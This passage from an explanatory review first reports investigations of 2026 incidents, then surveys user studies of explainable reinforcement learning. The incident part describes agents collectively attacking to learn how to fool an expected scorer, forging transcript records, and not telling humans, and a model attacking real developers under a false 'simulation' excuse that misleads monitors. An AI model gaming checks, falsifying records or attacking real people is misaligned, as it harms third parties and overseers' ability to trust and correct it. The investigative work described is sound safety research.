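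Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

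To find out how much of the board's activity these records covered, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the activity. The transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of it, because parts of many were missing.

Tracing messages to their writers and readers also showed how the agents divided work. One agent, acting as a coordinator, sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

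Copies of the same model may have the same idea independently, so similar behaviour doesn't always mean that one agent influenced another. Logs of agents' written reasoning can help distinguish independent invention from copying, as they did for the mailboxes on the message board. On 9 July, an agent created a personal directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list of messages too crowded and made its own mailbox. In its reasoning, it described this as a new convention, so it had probably not seen the earlier one. The next day, another agent inspected a mailbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention", and made one for itself. The message board alone would have shown three mailboxes in a row, but the written reasoning makes it likely that the second was invented separately and the third was copied.

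In one case the log comes close to showing what Lowe and colleagues call listening, where a message changes what its receiver does. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, worried that this would be improper, and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected, and the first decided not to send the email, giving the objection as its reason. The first agent might have decided against the email anyway, but the log records the question, the objection and the decision in that order.

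Most of the evidence of influence is weaker than this. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack joined in, usually soon after they arrived. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, with similar tasks and the same opportunity, so they might have attacked without the board's encouragement. Finding out how many would have done so requires running the agents again with the encouraging messages removed. The investigators couldn't do this because they had no access to the main model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents.

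### Working out the motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents in the attack were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way. The agents had already worked out what to submit, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the result without solving the task as intended. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer.

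OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. The attack would seem pointless to someone who saw only their actions and the real scoring rules. Only the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer explains it, as with the drone that expected a treasure chest where there was none.

The main evidence for this belief is the agents' written reasoning, but their conduct also supports it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, to learn something about the scorer for the others. An agent that thought it could simply submit its result would have had no reason to do this. Many of these agents had less to lose than this suggests, however, because they had little time left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

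The investigators also had AI agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could be tagged with several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
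| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents had to choose one main motive for each agent studied, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators warn that these motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's run to see how the scorer had treated it. Agents have between three and four tags on average. The tags show which reasons appeared in the agents' thinking, but not which would have been enough to make an agent join.

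Helping others was a recorded reason for only about a fifth of these agents, although the investigators also found many agents sharing discoveries with no obvious benefit to themselves. The investigators describe this sharing as a wish to help the "collective". The behaviour may also come from training. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to work with other agents in certain situations, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

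### How sure the investigators could be

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and expect that others remain. They did not have time to check the motive tags in detail. If people independently tagged even 20 of the 100 transcripts, comparing the results would give some idea of how often the agents' tags were right.

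GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' reasons look better than they were. They saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The agents also tampered with some of the records. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false records of actions or results. All the forgeries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More careful ones would be harder to find, so the true number could be higher. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which is one reason to trust it more than the record of their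 actions in this case.

Findings that something was absent are the least certain. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none that did so. It also found very little reasoning about hiding from human investigators, as opposed to automated checks. The finding that no agent told a human is fairly convincing, since a report would probably have left other traces. But a plan to hide from humans might not appear in the log, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out clearer cases.

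### Changing the facts and running it again

The investigators at OpenAI could only read logs of what had already happened. After another incident in the same month, July 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were able to run the model again. They had been testing models on cybersecurity challenges with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

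The model's written reasoning included the excuse that the people involved were part of the simulation. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of the reasoning that contradicts this excuse, describing the website the model was using as more likely to be "genuinely real". In its early technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

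There are at least two ways to read such a log. The model may have sincerely but carelessly believed that the people were simulated, and attacked for that reason. Or it may have been going to attack anyway, and offered the belief only as a justification. The two readings suggest different remedies, since better information about the situation would stop the first kind of attack but not the second. *TriEx* (April 2026) deals with mismatches of this general kind, between what language-model agents say, believe and do.

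Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compared them by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation and changing the facts. If the belief caused the attack, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person should have made attacks less common, but AISI found that it did not. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. As in the original incident, it frequently reasoned on invalid grounds that the people were simulated.

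This is good evidence that the decision did not depend on the stated reason. It works like the deletion test for attributions. One objection is that the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. A statement that somebody is real could itself be part of a test, and in these reruns the person was in fact simulated. The model's answers to direct questions count against this objection but don't rule it out, because a model may treat a fact differently when asked about it directly than in the middle of a long task.

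Anthropic reached a similar view of the model's reasoning when it assessed other incidents on the live internet. It found that Claude often ignored or misread signs that it was not in a simulation, and called this "biased reasoning". The two descriptions differ slightly, because a belief reached through biased reasoning can still affect what the model does, whereas the reruns suggest that the attacks would often have happened without the belief.

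Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it thought the situation was simulated. This seems right, given how little the attacks depended on what the model was told. They also point out that invalid justifications make monitoring harder, because a monitor that accepts the stated reason will mistake a deliberate attack for a misunderstanding. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) adds that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which limits what anyone can learn from a log.

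Reruns are less reliable when the model can tell that it is being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Both explanations predict a lower attack rate, so the rate alone can't be used to choose between them. A more useful experiment would make the simulation harder to recognise and check whether the newer models attack more often as they mention being tested less. Even then, a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

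## Experiments on whether people understand the agent better

An explanation can be faithful to an agent without helping people understand it. Researchers have to test explanations on people to find out whether they help, but many studies don't include such a test. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

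### Tasks and ratings

The usual task is to predict the agent's next action. Researchers can get the correct answer by running the policy, but people sometimes predict the right action for the wrong reason. If the empty corridor robot is in square 3, somebody who thinks it is heading for the end of the corridor will predict "left", and so will somebody who knows about the parcel.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe several alternatives in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. In *goal identification*, researchers train several agents in one environment with different rewards, show people an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and ask which goal it is pursuing. This tests understanding over a longer stretch of behaviour, but researchers must train a separate agent for each goal. People can also predict the agent's next sub-goal, but there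 is no agreed way to determine the correct answer. Another task is to identify which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. For teams of agents, Boggess and colleagues asked people to judge whether the agents could carry out a given plan.

The choice of task limits which explanations researchers can test fairly. For example, if people are asked to predict the robot's next action, an explanation that mentions that action gives away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to find out how much people can work out themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a related design for language models, in which the same people predict a model's answer to a yes-or-no question before and after reading its explanation. They are told to predict the model's answer even if they think it is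 wrong.

Many studies also ask people to rate explanations, typically from 1 to 5, on qualities such as how satisfying or understandable they are. These ratings are easy to collect and can indicate whether people would want to use a tool. But they are weak evidence of understanding, because someone who misunderstands an explanation may be just as satisfied with it as someone who understands it. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

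### Identifying Ms. Pacman's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill and each ghost.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus 0.5 points for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They then recruited 100 people online and asked each 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. One kind was a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training. Another was a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, in words and a graph. The other two, which covered only the current decision, were a sentence describing the agent's next action and a saliency map for that action. Participants answered each question by choosing one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent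 of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the videos, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right. With each of the other explanations, between five and nine people did. About 5% of people would do so by guessing.

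The forecasts worked well for only one goal. Participants identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, which implies an average of about 30 per cent for the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. The forecasts probably contained enough information to identify the other goals too. An agent that earns 0.5 points for every step alive should have a nearly flat forecast, whereas dots bring separate rewards of 1 point, but readers can use this difference only if they know how the rewards work. The low score is therefore evidence against showing these forecasts to the general public, but engineers who know the reward function might do much better.

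The descriptions of the next action also did best on one goal, survival, with 46.5 per cent correct. But participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers for this method, so they would have got about 36 per cent of the survival questions right even if their choices had nothing to do with the explanation. Correct answers took longer on average than wrong ones for this method, perhaps because some people stopped to imagine how the action could serve each goal.

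With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. Participants weren't aware of the problem. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and only 24 per cent of those answers were correct. Confidence was more informative for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones. (The five "very unconfident" answers, four of them correct, are too few to count against this pattern.)

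Participants' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. They gave the next-action descriptions almost the same score for understanding as the videos, although they identified the goal only about half as often with the descriptions. The method they rated highest was also the most accurate, but they rated the forecasts lowest on both scales even though the forecasts came second in accuracy. Within each method, people who rated an explanation as easy or clear were no more accurate than others.

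According to Towers and colleagues, two earlier studies of agents with different rewards also found that people performed poorly but felt confident. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants tried to identify what mattered most to a Pacman agent, such as pills or ghosts. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it prioritised neither.

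In the 2025 survey, several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks partway through. The agents sometimes played badly, judged by their own goals. These problems may have lowered all four scores, but they don't obviously explain why the videos did so much better than the rest.

### Showing the agent at work

A simpler reason for the videos' success is that they showed the agent pursuing its goal. Anyone who watches Ms. Pacman chase ghosts can guess that ghosts earn points, without learning anything about how the network chose its moves. The other explanations showed no more than the agent's next action.

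The study had no group that watched ordinary footage of the agent, so we can't tell whether choosing a similar situation from training made any difference. Randomly chosen clips might also have led to 53 per cent accuracy. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what an agent is trying to do, but it matters to a developer, who can usually watch the agent anyway and needs an explanation to add something to that.

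The same behaviour can also fit more than one goal. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers named pills and ghosts and only 41 named dots. An agent that clears the maze of dots will probably eat some pills too, and a short clip may not show whether it was aiming for dots or pills.

Studies of HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips of an agent's most important moments, raise the same question of what the selection adds. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* includes the comparison that the Ms. Pacman study lacked, showing some participants HIGHLIGHTS clips and others clips sampled uniformly from the agent's play. In *I Don't Think So*, participants chose the better of two Frogger agents after watching either HIGHLIGHTS clips or clips of situations where the two agents disagreed.

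Tasks that ask participants which agent is better need to define "better". In *GANterfactual-RL*, an agent that had learned to avoid ghosts scored 944 points on average, compared with 2,036 for an agent that hunted them, but it survived about nine times as long. Whether a participant would be right to prefer it depends on whether the task judges agents by score or by survival time.

### Predicting moves in StarCraft II

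Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Each person watched five 15-second clips of an agent playing a simplified StarCraft II. Three groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken a certain action, and the fourth saw only the clips. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four of these, the agent's behaviour followed a chain of causes that participants had already seen, and in the other four, participants had to combine parts of different chains.

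A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong prediction none, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The scoring makes the lower groups look better than they were, because someone who answered "I don't know" every time would get 8 points. If "I don't know" earns nothing, the averages correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal chains and 4.2 without any explanation. This gain of a little over one correct prediction per person is statistically significant (p = 0.005), as is the gain over the list of relevant variables (p = 0.035). The more detailed version did not do significantly better than no explanation under the original scoring.

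This is good evidence that the explanations taught people something useful, partly because the study included a group without explanations. However, people may have learned more about the game than about the agent. The causal graph describes how the game works, and anyone who knows this can better predict what a sensible player will do. Participants' experience of StarCraft didn't predict their scores, which counts somewhat against this interpretation, though the simplified game differed from the normal one. An agent with an odd habit would provide a better test, because knowing the game wouldn't help people predict that habit.

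The ratings again did not match the prediction results. People with causal explanations predicted more accurately, but they did not rate their understanding significantly higher than the other groups did, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly either. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed modest differences.

### Judging a team's plans

Boggess and colleagues recruited 88 people through university mailing lists to test their explanations of why a team of robots doesn't follow a different plan. Participants saw a plan that the robots could carry out, a second plan that they couldn't, and an explanation of what was wrong with the second one. They then decided whether a third plan was feasible. Each person answered four questions with the new explanations and four with explanations adapted from an earlier method for single agents. On average, participants answered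 3.1 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the adapted ones.

The second figure is surprisingly low, since picking "yes" or "no" at random would give two out of four on average. Participants could also answer "not sure", which accounts for some of the missing points. The paper's example suggests another reason. The second plan has two faults, but the older method's explanation includes only the first, that the robots have to deal with the fire before the obstacle. In the third plan, the robots fight the fire first, but robot I tries to rescue the victim without the help it needs from robot III. Someone who has read the older explanation would reasonably but wrongly conclude that this plan will work.

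Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants couldn't answer this question without the missing fact. Two of the four questions for each method involved plans with several problems, and the older method could also miss the need for cooperation in the other two. The experiment therefore shows that people do better when an explanation contains the answer. Including the answer is an advantage of the new method, but comparing explanations that contain the same facts would better test whether the new method presents them well.

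The ratings barely reflected the difference in scores. Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions, but the effects were small. They did not rate the new explanations as significantly more complete, although the older ones often left out the fact people needed.

The 2025 work on robots without a shared clock includes two smaller studies. In the first, Boggess and colleagues had 20 people answer six questions with each of two summaries. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. Participants answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with the new summary, based on Hasse diagrams, and 3.1 with the older one, which showed a separate graph for each robot. The new summary had a table of who did which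 task, a list of rules about the order of tasks, and the three most common plans with their likelihoods. Participants could therefore look up many of the answers, whereas with the separate graphs they had to work out how the robots cooperated.

The researchers told participants their scores before asking for ratings, but the new summary still got significantly higher ratings only for completeness. In the second study, 21 people used explanations to predict when robots would do a task, why they wouldn't do it and what they would do next. The new explanations led to significantly better predictions and higher ratings on all seven scales, so performance and ratings can agree. The older explanations again omitted some relevant information, in this case tasks whose order was uncertain.

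### Finding a planted fault

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies of ASQ-IT, the tool that searches recordings for clips that match a user's query. The first tested whether people without training in logic could use it. The analysis included 38 of the 40 participants. They matched queries with videos or written descriptions, choosing from four options each time, and about 90 per cent of them were right on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misreading the constraints on what happens during a clip. The result shows that people can learn to use the menus, which they must do before they can use the tool to learn about the agent.

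In the second study, 13 graduate students had to find a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other vehicles. Participants first watched two clips of the fault and suggested causes. Eight participants then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT, and the other five used 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. They could score up to three points for naming the exact trigger.

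| Tool | Participants | Score before using the tool | Final score | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The direction of change favours ASQ-IT, but the groups are too small to show whether it is the better tool. If the tools were equally good, ASQ-IT users would do at least this well at finding the exact trigger about 30 per cent of the time. They also had more room to improve, because only two of the eight had initially included the correct trigger among their guesses, compared with four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group. Part of the fall in the HIGHLIGHTS group comes from the scoring. At first, participants could earn two points for a list of guesses that included the right one. The final answer had to be a single guess, so anyone who had earned two points this way could only go up to three or drop to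 one or zero.

How participants worked is more informative than their scores. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their original ideas after watching clips they had asked for, and four of those six improved their answers. One participant, for example, searched for cases where the car was above another vehicle but not in lane 2, to see whether the fault still appeared. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't request the clips they needed to rule out an idea, and three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one.

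The task also suited ASQ-IT unusually well, because the researchers defined the trigger using two facts that appear in its menus. A real fault might depend on something missing from the menus, such as the car's speed. Repeating the study with such faults would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Expert players

Most of these studies used students or members of the public, who may not resemble the people who debug or supervise agents. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) recruited eight experienced strategy game players, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. The players examined agents for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which each side controls many units. The explanations were graphs showing which quantities, such as the numbers of barracks and long-range fighters, influence which others. MicroRTS experts chose the quantities, and a statistical model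 estimated the influences from recorded games.

Eight players each predicted what would happen a few steps after a given moment, both with a graph and without one. All eight were right with the graph, compared with four without it. Each player seems to have answered one question in each condition, in which case four players did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, four such changes would all favour it one time in 16. The researchers say the study was too small for statistical comparisons.

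The two conditions differed in more than the graph. Players without it could look back at earlier moments in the game and see Shapley attributions for each feature, while players with it couldn't look back. The result is encouraging for the graph, since the players with the graph did well despite having less of the game to look at, but it doesn't isolate what helped them.

Expertise in the game didn't make the graphs easy to read. One graph showed that heavy fighters reduced the number of long-range fighters and that long-range fighters reduced the number of heavy fighters. One player found this contradictory until the experimenter explained that it represented a choice of which type to produce. Players rated the graphs above 4 out of 5 on most measures, including all those for trust, but this is not strong evidence because there were only eight players and they gave their ratings after an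 interview with the researchers.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn recordings or attribution scores into ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to read than graphs. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise 50 episodes of an agent moving around a simple grid. Hand-written rules first converted each observation and action into text. The model's summaries agreed substantially with those written by six experts in reinforcement learning.

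In a user study, people preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and were as good or better at identifying which agent a summary described. The text had a clear advantage because the language model had processed all 50 episodes, while the videos showed only a few selected moments. The summaries could therefore include, for instance, that an agent usually finished in 15 to 25 steps. Comparing the videos with text summaries of the same clips would make it easier to separate the benefit of text from the benefit of more evidence.

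*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 131 people, that tested explanations in a planning task rather than in reinforcement learning. About half got explanations through a language model, and the rest used a comparison version. Participants earned a bonus of up to £5 based on the quality of their best plan, so the experiment measured what people could do with the explanations. However, the researchers kept only participants who had opened the explanations at least once. If one version discouraged more people from opening them, this rule would hide the problem and could make the two groups no longer comparable.

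Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, had experts check the content of such explanations instead of testing them on users. Seven language models explained single actions in two simple control tasks, one of which was landing a spacecraft. Each explanation got 0 to 2 points for *soundness* (whether it correctly described what the action did and how this served the agent's goal) and 0 to 2 for *fidelity* (whether it named the features to which an attribution method had given the most weight). A typical soundness error was to describe an engine as correcting a tilt that it would make worse.

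In the landing task, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness with an ordinary prompt and 1.84 when it repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own explanations. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 0.48 to 1.90 after training on examples of good explanations. The reasoning model o1-preview got full marks in both tasks without either method, so the test is too easy to distinguish between today's much stronger models.

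A more basic limitation of the fidelity score is that the prompt already contained the attribution scores. A model could get a perfect fidelity score by repeating them in a sensible sentence, even if they did not reflect what the agent relied on.

Belouadah and colleagues also tried to replace the experts with a panel of three language models. The panel gave the same score as the experts for 76 per cent of explanations on soundness and 72 per cent on fidelity. But the experts had given the top score of two points to between 70 and 75 per cent of explanations, so a judge that always gave two points would have matched them about as often. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.63 on soundness and 0.61 on fidelity, where 1 is perfect, which suggests that the panel had some ability to spot bad explanations. All three judges were also among the models being evaluated. Even accurate soundness scores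 don't measure whether readers learn anything from the explanations. Testing that would require giving readers the explanations and having them predict what the spacecraft does in situations they haven't seen.
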